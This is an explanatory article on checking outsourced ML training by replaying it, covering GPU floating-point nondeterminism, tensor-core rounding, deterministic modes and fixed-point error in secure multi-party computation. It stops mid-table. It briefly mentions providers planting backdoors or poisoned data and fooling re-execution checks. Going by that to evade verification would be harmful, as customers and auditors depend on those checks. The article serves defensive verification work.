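# Numerical nondeterminism across GPUs and secure multi-party computation, and the checking of machine-learning training results

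## Checking a training run by repeating it

Training verification means checking whether a machine-learning model came from the computation its maker declared. One approach is to repeat part of that computation. The party that ran the training (the *provider*) saves the model's state at intervals. A second party (the *verifier*) loads one of those states, repeats the declared training from there (a *replay*), and compares the results.

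Two parties who follow the same training procedure on different models of graphics processor (GPU) usually get slightly different numbers, because the GPUs round intermediate results differently. A mismatch between the provider's and verifier's results therefore doesn't prove that the provider departed from the declared procedure, as it would in exact arithmetic if the verifier were honest. *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper about re-executing GPU computations on an ordinary processor, treats a bit-for-bit comparison of outputs as insufficient for this reason. The verifier must either remove the differences or decide how large a difference to accept.

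### Who needs the check

Customers who outsource training have the most immediate reason to check it. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes an education start-up that pays a service to fine-tune (further train) a 70-billion-parameter Llama language model on the start-up's own data. The service could slip in examples that spread misinformation, plant a backdoor (behaviour that only certain prompts trigger), or train for less time than the customer paid for.

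Testing the returned model may not reveal any of this. In *OVIG*, a proposed protocol for auditing such services, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained the image classifier ResNet-152 twice, once normally and once while pushing ten chosen images towards labels of the attacker's choice. All ten attempts succeeded, and overall accuracy fell from 93.14% to 93.06%. Cryptographic proofs can show that training was done correctly, but they are slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 22 minutes for one batch of 16 inputs to an image classifier.

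The same problem arises in federated learning, where many clients, such as hospitals or phones, each train a shared model on data that never leaves them, and a central server combines the updates they send back. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPFL* that a client can skip the work, resend an old update or make one up. The server sees only the updates, and repeating the client's work would require the data that federated learning is meant to keep private.

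A more speculative use is arms control. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by researchers at the policy institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) ask how states could check each other's compliance with rules on large AI systems. They list six possible layers of verification, one of which includes partial re-execution to check that models were produced as declared. Physically secured chips would repeat declared computations, while sensors such as power meters would help check that the declared work adds up to the total computation. Repeating computations can check only declared training, so finding hidden data centres would require other methods. Baker and colleagues also say that detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-execution is an open problem.

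Finally, a developer may want the public to be able to check a model. Gensyn, a company that builds decentralised computing for machine learning, released a 1.61-billion-parameter language model for this purpose, together with its training data and intermediate states. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the release.

### One step of training

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, its *weights*. Training changes them in small steps. Each step takes a *batch*, a handful of examples from the training data, runs the network on them and computes the *loss*, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the right answers. Next comes the *gradient*: a list with one entry, or coordinate, per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. The step ends by moving every weight a little way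 against its gradient. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, an early proposal for proving training by replay, write this as

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\nabla_{W_{i-1}}\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{i-1}$$

where $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the weights before and after step $i$, $\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{i-1}$ is the loss averaged over the batch, and $\eta$ is the *learning rate*, which sets the size of the move.

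Suppose a network has a single weight, $w = 2$, and predicts $wx$. For an example with input 3 and right answer 5, it predicts 6. The squared-error loss is 1, and its gradient is $2(wx - 5)x = 6$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is $2 - 0.06 = 1.94$. A real run updates millions or billions of weights over thousands of steps. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a small difference at one step affects all the later ones.

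In most training, each weight update also depends on earlier gradients. The *optimizer*, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, often keeps running averages, which are called the *optimizer state*. Momentum methods accumulate past gradients, and AdamW, a common choice for language models, tracks an average of the gradients and another of their squares. A verifier who received the weights at step 5,000 without the optimizer state would compute the gradient correctly but still get the wrong update.

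### What a replay has to hold fixed

Before a comparison means anything, the two parties must agree on every input to the computation. In *OVIG*, Su and colleagues have the customer publish a full task description before the provider starts:

- the initial weights, the dataset, and which weights the training may change;
- the training rule, including the optimizer, the loss, the batch size, the preprocessing and the condition for stopping;
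- the settings that vary from step to step, such as the learning-rate schedule, the order of the data and the random seeds;
- the numerical precision of the arithmetic.

The provider also keeps any optimizer state the verifier will need to restart from a recorded point. The number of steps between consecutive recorded points is the *stride*.

Two training runs with the same random seed can still use different random numbers. Training uses random numbers, for example to shuffle data, and a seed is the starting value from which a generator produces its sequence. A CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU each have their own generator, and Donaghy and colleagues note that these produce three different sequences from one seed. Even on a single NVIDIA GPU, which parallel lane draws which number depends on how the software divided the work. Their remedy is a generator that computes the value at position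 $i$ from only the seed and $i$, so the division of work does not affect it.

Data order can also differ between the original run and the repeat. Ordinary data loaders hand out batches in an order that depends on the number of machines, so a verifier with one GPU would see different batches from a provider with hundreds. For OPEN-1B, Donaghy and colleagues first define a single numbered sequence of text windows, each 4,097 tokens (word fragments) long, and then assign the windows to machines. With $R$ parallel workers, worker $r$ takes window $m$ if dividing $m$ by $R$ leaves remainder $r$. Adding machines changes which worker loads each window but not the order of the windows.

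Because a replay uses the same data as the original run, it cannot detect a client that faithfully runs the declared procedure on poisoned data. In *OPFL*, Su and colleagues leave that threat to other defences.

### How computers store and round numbers

Neural networks compute in *floating point*, which works like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. In the definition that Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023) give in *Floating-point arithmetic*, a binary floating-point number has the form

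$$x = M \cdot 2^{\,e-p+1}, \qquad |M| \le 2^p - 1$$

where the integer $M$ is the *significand*, which carries the digits, and the integer $e$ is the *exponent*, which sets the scale. The *precision* $p$ is the number of bits in the significand. Three formats matter for training:

| Format | Bits of precision | Roughly, in decimal digits | Gap between 1 and the next number | Largest finite value |
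|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 (single precision) | 24 | 8 | 0.00000012 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 (half precision) | 11 | 4 | 0.00098 | 65,504 |
| BF16 (bfloat16) | 8 | 3 | 0.0078 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

BF16 and FP16 are both 16-bit formats, but BF16 uses more bits for the exponent because experiments at Google suggested that neural-network training is more sensitive to range than to precision.

The gaps between representable numbers widen as the numbers grow. Higham (2020), in *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?*, gives 65,280, 65,536 and 66,048 as three consecutive BF16 numbers. The hardware must round any result that falls between them. The usual rule picks the nearest representable number or, when two are equally near, the one whose significand is even. Under this rule, 65,536 + 200 in BF16 gives 65,536.

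For results within a format's normal range, rounding to nearest changes a value by at most a fraction $2^{-p}$ of its size, which is about 0.4% in BF16 and 0.000006% in FP32. One such error is harmless, but computing a gradient takes a huge number of additions and multiplications, most of which round, and the last bits of a long sum depend on the order in which the hardware adds the terms.

A second reason to include precision in the declared procedure is that a provider can save money by computing in FP16 and storing the results as if they were FP32. In *OVIG*, Su and colleagues treat this as an attack, so a verifier must distinguish it from ordinary rounding.

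### Hashes and Merkle trees

A verifier also needs to know that the provider did not change its records after learning which part of the run the verifier would repeat. Cryptographic hashes make such changes detectable. A cryptographic *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the common SHA-256), and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. By publishing the hash of a checkpoint (a saved state of the model), the provider *commits* to that checkpoint. When the provider later reveals the file, anyone can recompute the hash to check that it is the same file.

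A training run can produce many checkpoint hashes, so protocols arrange them in a *Merkle tree*. The leaves are the hashes of the individual checkpoints, and each node above them is the hash of its children. The single hash at the top, the root, commits the provider to the whole sequence. To prove that a checkpoint belongs to a tree of 1,024, the provider reveals the checkpoint and ten hashes, which are enough to recompute the path up to the root.

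Srivastava and colleagues use such trees to settle disputes. The verifier repeats the whole training run, builds its own tree and compares its root with the trainer's. If the roots differ, the two parties binary-search their trees for neighbouring checkpoints where the first hash agrees and the second does not. A judge then needs to examine only the training between those two checkpoints.

This works only if honest training gives identical bits. Hash functions are designed so that changing one bit in a file of many gigabytes produces a hash with no visible relation to the old one. Comparing hashes can therefore show that two checkpoints differ, but not whether they differ in the last digit of one weight or in everything. If the two runs used different types of GPU, the search would lead the judge to the first harmless rounding difference as if the cheating had happened there.

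Hashes are still useful when the replay's bits differ from the original run's, provided they are used only to prove that the numbers the provider reveals are the ones it committed to. Both *OVIG* and *OPFL* use hashes this way. The verifier then compares the revealed numbers themselves with those from its replay, so it can allow for a small difference.

### The same machine and different machines

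Donaghy and colleagues distinguish two properties that people often confuse. *Determinism* means that a computation returns the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. *Bitwise reproducibility* means that it returns the same bits on different hardware, such as two models of GPU. Software documentation often promises "deterministic" training, but a run that repeats exactly on one GPU can still give a different result on another.

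PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, has settings that limit nondeterminism for a specific platform, device and software release. Its documentation page *Reproducibility* (2026) gives no guarantee across releases or platforms, and states that CPU and GPU results may differ even with identical seeds. Srivastava and colleagues found that training still diverged between three types of GPU when the software version, seed and deterministic settings were all the same. Models that diverge in this way can have similar overall accuracy but give very different individual predictions.

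### Replaying on private data

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a family of cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute on data none of them sees in full. Each party typically holds a random-looking share of every input. The parties compute on these shares together, then reveal an agreed output. A verifier would use MPC when the training data must stay private, as in federated learning, because a committee can replay a client's training step without any member seeing the client's examples.

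In *OPFL*, by Su and colleagues, the committee reveals only whether the client passed. This privacy holds as long as no more members collude than the protocol tolerates. Their *OVIG* protocol replays training on ordinary GPUs and gives no such protection during an audit. MPC also adds a numerical discrepancy of its own, because it represents numbers differently from a GPU.

### Two ways to be wrong

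The verifier ends up with two gradients, or two sets of weights, that are close without being equal. For gradients, the discrepancy at coordinate $j$ is

$$\Delta_j = \left|\,G^{\text{provider}}_j - G^{\text{verifier}}_j\,\right|$$

and the verifier must accept or reject on the strength of these numbers. It can reject a provider who did everything right, or accept a run that someone manipulated. The literature measures the two errors separately:

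$$\text{FRR} = \frac{\text{honest steps rejected}}{\text{honest steps checked}}, \qquad \text{ASR} = \frac{\text{manipulated steps that pass and reach their aim}}{\text{manipulated steps tried}}$$

FRR is the *false rejection rate* and ASR the *attack success rate*. Neither is very useful alone, because a verifier can reach an ASR of 0% by rejecting everything, as Su and colleagues observe in *OPFL*, or an FRR of 0% by accepting everything. A verifier that requires identical bits from ordinary training on two different GPUs rejects nearly everything. Raising the tolerance reduces false rejections of honest providers but makes it easier for dishonest ones to pass.

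Under the *OVIG* rules, a provider who fails the check on a single stretch of training loses its payment and some or all of its deposit, even if the rejection is false. Between states, a false rejection would amount to a false accusation of breaking a treaty. It matters whether the FRR is given per check or per run, because a provider who faces many checks in one run is more likely to fail at least one by bad luck.

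*OPFL* counts an attack as successful only if the tampered gradient passes the check and achieves its purpose, such as turning a correct prediction into a wrong one. A tampered gradient that passes but changes no prediction counts as a failed attack, so an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% does not by itself mean that the verifier rejected every tampered step.

Anyone with the hardware can estimate an FRR by running honest training many times and counting rejections. But an ASR covers only the attacks that testers have tried, and a real attacker could use others.

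## Why two GPUs compute different gradients from the same inputs

The order in which a computer adds floating-point numbers can change the total. FP32 has 24 bits of precision, so just above 16,777,216 (which is $2^{24}$) it can represent only even integers. As a result,

$$(16777216 + 1) + 1 = 16777216, \qquad 16777216 + (1 + 1) = 16777218.$$

On the left, the exact result of the first addition is 16,777,217, which lies halfway between two FP32 numbers. Under the tie rule it rounds to 16,777,216, and the second 1 is lost in the same way. On the right, the two ones are added first to make 2, and adding 2 to the large number gives an exact sum. BF16 has only 8 bits of precision, so the same thing happens at 256, where $(256 + 1) + 1$ gives 256 but $256 + (1 + 1)$ gives 258. Adding a hundred ones to 256 one at a time still gives 256, while adding the ones together first gives 356.

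Floating-point addition is therefore not *associative*, meaning that the result can depend on how the terms are grouped. The order of the two inputs in a single addition doesn't matter, since $a + b$ and $b + a$ give the same bits.

The relative error is largest when big terms cancel. *Hawkeye* gives an FP16 example with the numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 first gives 0, so the total is 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which FP16 rounds to −65,504, so the total is 0. Gradients are prone to such cancellation because some training examples push a weight up and others push it down, which can make the total much smaller than the terms.

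A *reduction* combines many numbers into one, and the *reduction order* is the way it groups them. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) represents this order as a tree whose leaves are the numbers and whose branching points are the additions. Summing $n$ numbers takes $n - 1$ additions. A program can do them one after another, or it can add pairs in parallel, then pairs of pairs, and finish in about $\log_2 n$ rounds. GPUs are fast because they do many additions at once, so the best tree depends on the hardware.

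### Following one weight gradient

Consider a layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$ to produce an output $y$. The gradient for a single weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \delta_{n,i}\, x_{n,j}$$

where $n$ runs over the tokens in the batch, $x_{n,j}$ is the layer's $j$-th input for token $n$, and $\delta_{n,i}$ is the rate at which the loss $L$ changes with the layer's $i$-th output for that token. A batch of eight text windows of 4,096 tokens each gives a sum of 32,768 products for every weight in the layer.

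The GPU can introduce differences at each stage of the work:

1. The forward pass computes $x_{n,j}$ from the earlier layers. This takes matrix multiplications, sums of squares in the normalisation layers, and exponentials in the attention layers.
2. The loss calculation turns the network's outputs into probabilities, which requires more exponentials and another sum.
3. The backward pass computes $\delta_{n,i}$ by carrying derivatives back from the loss, with another matrix multiplication at almost every layer.
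4. The GPU multiplies each $\delta_{n,i}$ by $x_{n,j}$ and adds up the products.
5. If several GPUs share the batch, they add their partial gradients together.

By stage 4, two GPUs usually have slightly different terms to add as well as different ways of adding them.

### Splitting a sum among threads

A GPU runs thousands of *threads* at once. In a plain reduction, such as the sum of squares in a normalisation layer, each thread first adds the values it holds. The threads then combine their results within groups of 32, called *warps*, and finally the warps combine theirs. Yang and colleagues point out that changing the number of threads or the number of values each one holds changes how the additions are grouped.

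Merging two operations into one program to save time can have the same effect. A blog post, *Training-Inference Parity in MoE Models*, describes a normalisation step that computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$ on its own but $(a+c)+(b+d)$ after engineers merge it with the communication step before it. Choices like these stay the same from run to run on one GPU but change with the type of GPU, the software or the size of the data.

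Matrix multiplication performs stage 4 for all the weights in a layer at once. The GPU divides the output into rectangular *tiles* and gives each tile to a block of threads. Yang and colleagues find that, for 16-bit inputs on tensor cores, tile size by itself doesn't cause numerical differences, though people often blame it for them. Each weight's gradient has its own running total, which adds the tokens' contributions in the same order whatever the shape of the tile.

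Splitting the sum itself does affect the result. In *split-K*, the software divides the 32,768 tokens into, say, four parts of 8,192, sums each part and then adds the four results. This keeps more of the GPU busy when there are few output tiles. The best number of parts depends on how many processors the chip has, so it can differ between GPU types. The precision in which the software stores the partial sums also affects the result.

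### Atomic additions

Unlike most of these causes, *atomic additions* often give different bits from run to run on the same machine. An atomic addition lets many threads add to the same place in memory without overwriting one another. The additions happen in the order the threads arrive, which depends on scheduling and small delays in reading memory. Classic split-K merges its partial sums this way, so two runs on one GPU can give different results. A version that stores the partial sums and adds them in a fixed order gives the same bits every time.

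Atomic additions are also a natural way to compute the gradient of a language model's embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Every occurrence of a token in the batch adds to the same row of the gradient.

In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) ran PyTorch operations 10,000 times under many settings on an NVIDIA H100 and found that the outputs of only a handful varied. The operation that varied most was *index_add*, which adds rows of one array into chosen rows of another. Its outputs differed by up to about 5 parts in a million on average.

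They then trained a small network to classify 2,708 scientific papers, making ten passes over the data, with *index_add* as the only source of variation. A thousand identical runs all produced different weights, although their losses were similar. A verifier who reran the training and required bit-identical weights would have rejected every one of these honest runs, even when using the provider's own GPU.

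When Shanmugavelu and colleagues summed a million numbers on a V100 using only atomic additions, the errors were not normally distributed. They could not explain the shape of the distribution because NVIDIA does not publish the details of its scheduler. A tolerance that assumes Gaussian noise could therefore be wrong even for a simple sum.

### Which program the library selects

A program that runs on a GPU is called a *kernel*. NVIDIA's closed-source matrix library, cuBLAS, contains many kernels for the same multiplication and chooses one based on the type of GPU and the shape of the matrices. It makes the same choice each time on one machine, but on another GPU it may choose a kernel that splits the sum differently.

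Yang and colleagues inferred these hidden divisions from the GPU's outputs. They filled a row with zeros except for three numbers: a tiny one at the start, and 1,024 and −1,024 side by side further along. If all three fall in the same part of the sum, the tiny number is lost when it is added to 1,024, and the answer is zero. If the pair falls wholly in a later part, it cancels there and the answer is the tiny number. They moved the pair along a row of 576 entries on a GB300, a recent NVIDIA GPU, and found that the GPU split the row into three parts of 192.

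They used many such tests to build their own kernels, which they compared with cuBLAS on 110,813 random matrix shapes. The results matched bit for bit except on 60 shapes, where a cuBLAS bug left out the end of a very long sum.

Some software selects kernels by *autotuning*, which times several candidates and keeps the fastest. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same search on three types of NVIDIA GPU (A100, L40S and H100). The search selected the same configuration on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating it on a single GPU changed the selection for one of the nine, because small changes in timing altered which of several nearly equal candidates was fastest. Autotuning can therefore also cause differences between runs on the same GPU.

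Cooper and colleagues also measured how much the selection matters. They gave the three GPUs identical input bits for seven matrix multiplications and ran them in FP32 through cuBLAS, with the same software versions throughout. No multiplication gave the same bits on all three:

| Pair of GPUs | Multiplications that differed, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| A100 and L40S | 7 |
| H100 and L40S | 5 |
| A100 and H100 | 4 |

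When two GPUs disagreed, 88–99% of the output numbers differed, and the largest difference ranged from 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ of the output's overall scale. With substitute kernels that used a fixed order of addition and standard FP32 arithmetic, all seven outputs matched on all three GPUs. This is good evidence that kernel selection caused the differences. The shapes tested came from language-model inference, but computing a weight gradient is the same kind of operation.

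Cooper and colleagues had three language models answer mathematics and science questions in BF16, always choosing the most probable next token. For 31–100% of the questions, depending on the model and the question set, the text differed between at least one pair of GPUs.

Unnoticed differences in the inputs can easily distort measurements like this. One model's prompt template inserted the current date, so tests that ran past midnight used different inputs. This alone produced differences between GPUs on up to 37.6% of prompts, which looked like a hardware effect until the researchers held the date constant.

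### Batch shape

Kernel selection depends on matrix shape, so changing the batch size can change the result for an unchanged example. Cooper and colleagues compared the result for the first row of a batch with the result for that row computed alone. With cuBLAS on the A100 and H100, the bits differed at every batch size they tried from 2 upwards. Repeating the same batch on the same GPU would normally give the same bits, so the difference comes from the set-up rather than from variation between runs.

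Weight gradients depend more directly on the batch, because they are sums over its tokens. Suppose the provider processes all eight windows at once, but the verifier's GPU has less memory and must process two at a time. The verifier then adds four partial gradients where the provider computed one long sum. The two calculations are mathematically equivalent, but they group the terms differently. A declared procedure that gives only the total batch size doesn't specify the grouping.

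### Fused multiply-add and functions such as exp

Many processors can compute $ab + c$ in a single operation, a *fused multiply-add*, which rounds once at the end, whereas separate multiplication and addition round twice. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, the fused version of $1.01 \times 1.01 - 1.02$ gives 0.0001, while the separate version rounds 1.0201 to 1.02 and gives 0.

IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, specifies the result of a fused multiply-add exactly, so the ordinary cores of different GPUs agree on it if they receive the same inputs. Their results can differ when one compiler fuses the multiplication and addition and another doesn't. Once compiled, a program performs the same operations every time, but Yang and colleagues note that the graphics driver sometimes does the final compilation when the program loads. A driver update can then change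 the bits of the result on the same GPU.

IEEE 754 recommends but does not require correct rounding for functions such as exp. Software libraries approximate these functions with different formulas, so their results can differ in the last bit. The same library on the same GPU normally returns the same result, so these differences appear between vendors, between software versions, and between CPUs and GPUs. They enter the gradient computation early, through the attention layers and the loss, and carry into every later sum.

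### Inside the tensor core

Modern training does most of its multiplication in *tensor cores*, which multiply two small matrices in one instruction and add the products to a running total. They do not follow IEEE 754, and NVIDIA does not document how they round. Researchers have reconstructed their behaviour by feeding them carefully chosen numbers.

Before a tensor core adds a group of products, it lines them up against the largest, as one lines up decimal points when adding on paper. It keeps a limited number of binary places and cuts off anything smaller. *Hawkeye* finds this number by adding the products 1, −1 and $2^{-c}$. The exact sum is $2^{-c}$, so the largest $c$ for which the hardware does not return 0 is the number of places it keeps. This was 24 on Ampere GPUs such as the A100 and 25 on Hopper GPUs such as the H100.

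In a second test, with $2^{-24} + 2^{-25}$ as the small number, Ampere returned $2^{-24}$. Rounding a tie to even would have given $2^{-23}$, so the hardware dropped the $2^{-25}$ bit.

Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, carried out similar tests on eleven NVIDIA GPUs, and Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, did the same for AMD's equivalent units. For 16-bit inputs and FP32 outputs they found:

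| GPU | Products added at a time | Binary places kept | Extra bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 (FP16 only) | 4 | 23 | cut off |
| NVIDIA A100, L40S | 8 | 24 | cut off |
| NVIDIA H100, B200 | 16 | 25 | cut off |
| AMD MI100 | 4 in FP16, 2 in BF16 | all | rounded to nearest |

For example, the exact sum of five products, 1 and four copies of $2^{-25}$, is $1 + 2^{-23}$ (about 1.00000012), which FP32 can represent. According to these models, an A100 drops all four small products and returns 1, while an H100 keeps them and returns the exact sum. No choice of kernel can remove this difference as long as both GPUs do the addition in their tensor cores.

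On a V100, Khattak and Mikaitis added two copies of $2^{-23}$ to 2.25. The result included the small numbers when the 2.25 came from $1.5 \times 1.5$, but not when it came from $1 \times 2.25$, because the hardware leaves the product of 1.5 and 1.5 in an unnormalized form that has room for one more binary place.

GPU generations differ more in newer low-precision formats. With 8-bit inputs, the H100's dedicated instruction keeps 13 binary places, while the B200's keeps 25. Another H100 instruction first converts 8-bit inputs to FP16 and keeps 25 places, so two programs on the same GPU can also use different arithmetic.

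AMD's matrix units vary too. The MI100 supports FP16 numbers smaller than $2^{-14}$ (about 0.00006), but its successors, the MI210 and MI250, do not. Gradients often contain numbers that small. Khattak and colleagues conclude that software cannot make these matrix units reproduce one another's results. Software can still use the ordinary cores instead, as Cooper and colleagues did, though this is slower.

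A tensor core gives the same result whenever it runs the same instruction on the same inputs, and the tests in *Hawkeye* found no sign that it reorders the terms. Tensor core arithmetic can therefore explain differences between types of GPU, but not between runs on one GPU. The A100 and L40S, however, use the same 16-bit arithmetic, as do the H100 and B200, so differences within those pairs should come from software. *Hawkeye* opens with an example in which an A100 and an L40S give different answers to one small multiplication, but this is hard to reconcile with its own finding that the two generations have the same structure.

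### How reliable the reconstructions are

The evidence for these models is strong but indirect. *Hawkeye*'s simulator matched the hardware bit for bit on 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices. Khattak and Mikaitis tested their models on ensembles of up to ten million random inputs and corrected them until every result matched. But a single 16-term sum of 8-bit products has roughly $10^{77}$ possible inputs, so these tests cover only a tiny fraction of them. One correction came only because a user reported a mismatch involving extremely small BF16 products.

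Researchers have also disagreed about rounding. Valpey, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*, built a formal model of three generations of NVIDIA GPUs and concluded that, contrary to earlier reports, accumulation does not round towards zero. Two later studies, one by Khattak and Mikaitis and the other *Hawkeye*, found that the hardware cuts off extra bits, which amounts to rounding towards zero. Their models reproduced the hardware's output on large random tests, so they are safer to rely on for now.

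### Adding gradients from several GPUs

When several GPUs share a batch, each computes a gradient from its own tokens, and a communication library adds the results in an *all-reduce*. One common method arranges the GPUs in a ring and divides the gradient into chunks. Each chunk starts at a different GPU and passes around the ring, and each GPU adds its contribution in turn. *Training-Inference Parity in MoE Models* gives an example in which four GPUs compute one chunk as $r_0 + r_3 + r_2 + r_1$ and the next as $r_1 + r_0 + r_3 + r_2$, where $r_k$ is the contribution of GPU $k$. A weight's position in the gradient therefore affects the order in which its contributions are added, and so how their sum is rounded.

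A fixed ring adds the gradients in the same order on every run. That order changes with the number of GPUs or the communication method, even if every GPU is the same model. To match the results of a provider with hundreds of GPUs, a verifier with one GPU would have to use the same data and group the additions in the same way.

The same post shows that a more accurate replay can match the original less closely. It describes a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a small routing network sends each token to a few specialised parts of the model, called experts, and the model adds their outputs. The reference software rounded each expert's output to BF16 before adding. Another implementation added in FP32 and rounded once, which is more accurate, but its predictions for image tokens moved far from the reference. The gap closed when engineers restored the reference version. In such models, a rounding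 difference can also change a close routing decision, so that a token goes to a different expert and gradients appear in different weights.

### What deterministic mode fixes

PyTorch's deterministic mode deals mainly with variation between runs on one machine. According to Yang and colleagues, it replaces nondeterministic operations with deterministic versions, raises an error where no such version exists, and stops autotuning the kernels that perform reductions. This removes the atomic additions in the operations it covers. The slowdown depends on the operation. In the paper-classification experiment by Shanmugavelu and colleagues, training took 0.48 seconds with the deterministic version of *index_add* and 0.18 seconds without it.

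PyTorch's deterministic mode covers only what PyTorch controls, so kernels from outside PyTorch may still use atomic additions. Shanmugavelu and colleagues got an error when they requested a deterministic version of one operation, and they warn that the documentation may be wrong or incomplete.

Precision settings can also differ unnoticed. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, software may carry out an "FP32" multiplication on tensor cores in TF32, a format that first reduces the inputs to 11 bits of precision. PyTorch has a switch to prevent this, but Cooper and colleagues note that it does not affect kernels written in Triton, a popular language for GPU programming. Two parties could both declare FP32 and turn on deterministic mode, yet multiply at different precisions.

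Deterministic mode doesn't remove most of the causes of differences between GPU types. cuBLAS can still select different kernels on an A100 and an H100, their tensor cores still add in different ways, and results can still depend on batch size. This explains why Srivastava and colleagues saw training diverge between GPU types even with every deterministic setting switched on.

Some developers go further than the built-in mode. According to Yang and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own matrix library for its V4 model, so that batch size would no longer change the order of addition. For the backward pass, DeepSeek gave each processor on the GPU a separate buffer and added the buffers in a fixed order, which removed the race between atomic additions. These changes make training repeatable on one kind of hardware, but a verifier using a GPU with different tensor-core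 arithmetic could still get different bits.

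## Why secure multi-party computation gives different gradients

An MPC replay avoids most causes of disagreement between GPUs because it computes with integers, whose sum is the same in any order. But it introduces its own errors by storing real numbers in fixed point, rounding after multiplications (often at random), and approximating functions such as the exponential.

### Computing on shares

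The basic tool is *additive secret sharing*. To share an integer $x$ between two parties, its owner draws a random number $x_0$ for the first party and gives the second

$$x_1 = x - x_0 \bmod 2^{64}.$$

Here "mod $2^{64}$" means that numbers wrap around to zero after $2^{64}-1$. Each share alone looks random and reveals nothing about $x$, but the two add up to $x$ mod $2^{64}$.

The same scheme works with a smaller modulus. Modulo 256, the secret 7 might become the shares 200 and 63, because 263 wraps round to 7. To triple the secret, each party triples its own share, which gives 88 and 189. These add up to 277, which wraps round to 21. To add two secrets, each party adds its own shares of them. The parties don't need to exchange messages for either operation.

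Multiplying two secrets $x$ and $y$ does need messages, because neither party holds both factors of $x_0y_1$ or $x_1y_0$. The standard method uses a *Beaver triple*: shares of two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and of their product $c = ab$, which a trusted dealer hands out in advance. The parties reveal $d = x - a$ and $e = y - b$, which say nothing about $x$ and $y$ because $a$ and $b$ are random. They then use their shares to compute

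$$xy = c + db + ea + de.$$

All of this is exact, even on a GPU. GPUs have no fast multiplication for matrices of 64-bit integers, so *CRYPTEN* (Knott, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021), an MPC library modelled on PyTorch, splits each integer into 16-bit pieces and multiplies the pieces in 64-bit floating point. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method and shows that no rounding occurs as long as each sum has fewer than about two million terms. An A100 and an H100 that start from the same shares and the same random numbers should therefore produce the same bits.

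### Fixed-point numbers

Gradients are not integers, so the parties first have to convert them. In *fixed-point encoding* with $f$ fractional bits, a real number $a$ becomes the integer

$$\bar{a} = \text{round}(a \cdot 2^f) \bmod 2^{64}.$$

Negative numbers take up the top half of the range. Pentyala and colleagues set $f = 16$, as do You, Dong and colleagues (2025) in *PriFFT*, a system for fine-tuning language models under MPC. With this setting, 1.5 becomes 98,304, and the gap between neighbouring values is always $2^{-16}$, or about 0.0000153.

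A fixed-point encoding with 16 fractional bits multiplies each value by $2^{16}$ and rounds the result to an integer. A gradient of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ becomes 0.197, which rounds to zero. So does any value with a magnitude below half a step, about $7.6 \times 10^{-6}$. FP32 and BF16 both store numbers of this size at their full precision.

Multiplication creates a second problem. At $f = 16$, 0.1 becomes 6,554 and 0.3 becomes 19,661. Their product is

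$$6554 \times 19661 = 128858194,$$

which carries the factor $2^{16}$ twice. The parties must divide by $2^{16}$ to get back to the original scale, and this step is *truncation*. Without it, the scale would reach $2^{64}$ after four factors and leave no room for the number itself. Dividing here gives 1,966.22, which is not an integer, so the result is either 1,966 or 1,967. These decode to 0.029999 and 0.030014, and the right answer is 0.03.

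Parties can add up the products in a sum and truncate only the total, as Pentyala and colleagues do in matrix multiplication. A weight gradient that sums over 32,768 tokens then needs one truncation, but the encoding errors in its 32,768 pairs of factors still accumulate. If one factor in each pair is exactly 1 and the other is off by a random amount of up to half a step, the total will typically be off by about 0.0008, or 52 steps, far more than the final truncation adds.

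The placement of a division also matters more than in floating point. Training usually averages the loss over the tokens. If the software divides by 32,768 before the backward pass, a derivative of 0.2 becomes $6 \times 10^{-6}$ and encodes to zero. Dividing after adding up the products avoids this. In FP32 the two orders give the same result, because dividing by a power of two changes only the exponent.

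### Three ways to truncate

Neither party can see the number it has to truncate, and the methods differ in how they get round this:

| Method | Messages during truncation | Same result every time | Rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | many, for a secure comparison | yes | no |
| Probabilistic | one exchange | no | yes, in common versions |
| Local | none | no | yes |

In *local truncation*, each party divides its own share. Pentyala and colleagues give the rule, for an $\ell$-bit modulus, as

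$$x_0' = \left\lfloor \frac{x_0}{2^f} \right\rfloor, \qquad x_1' = 2^\ell - \left\lfloor \frac{2^\ell - x_1}{2^f} \right\rfloor \bmod 2^\ell,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Take the secret 10 modulo 256 and divide by 4, so that the exact answer is 2.5. The result depends on the random share:

| First share | Second share | After truncation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
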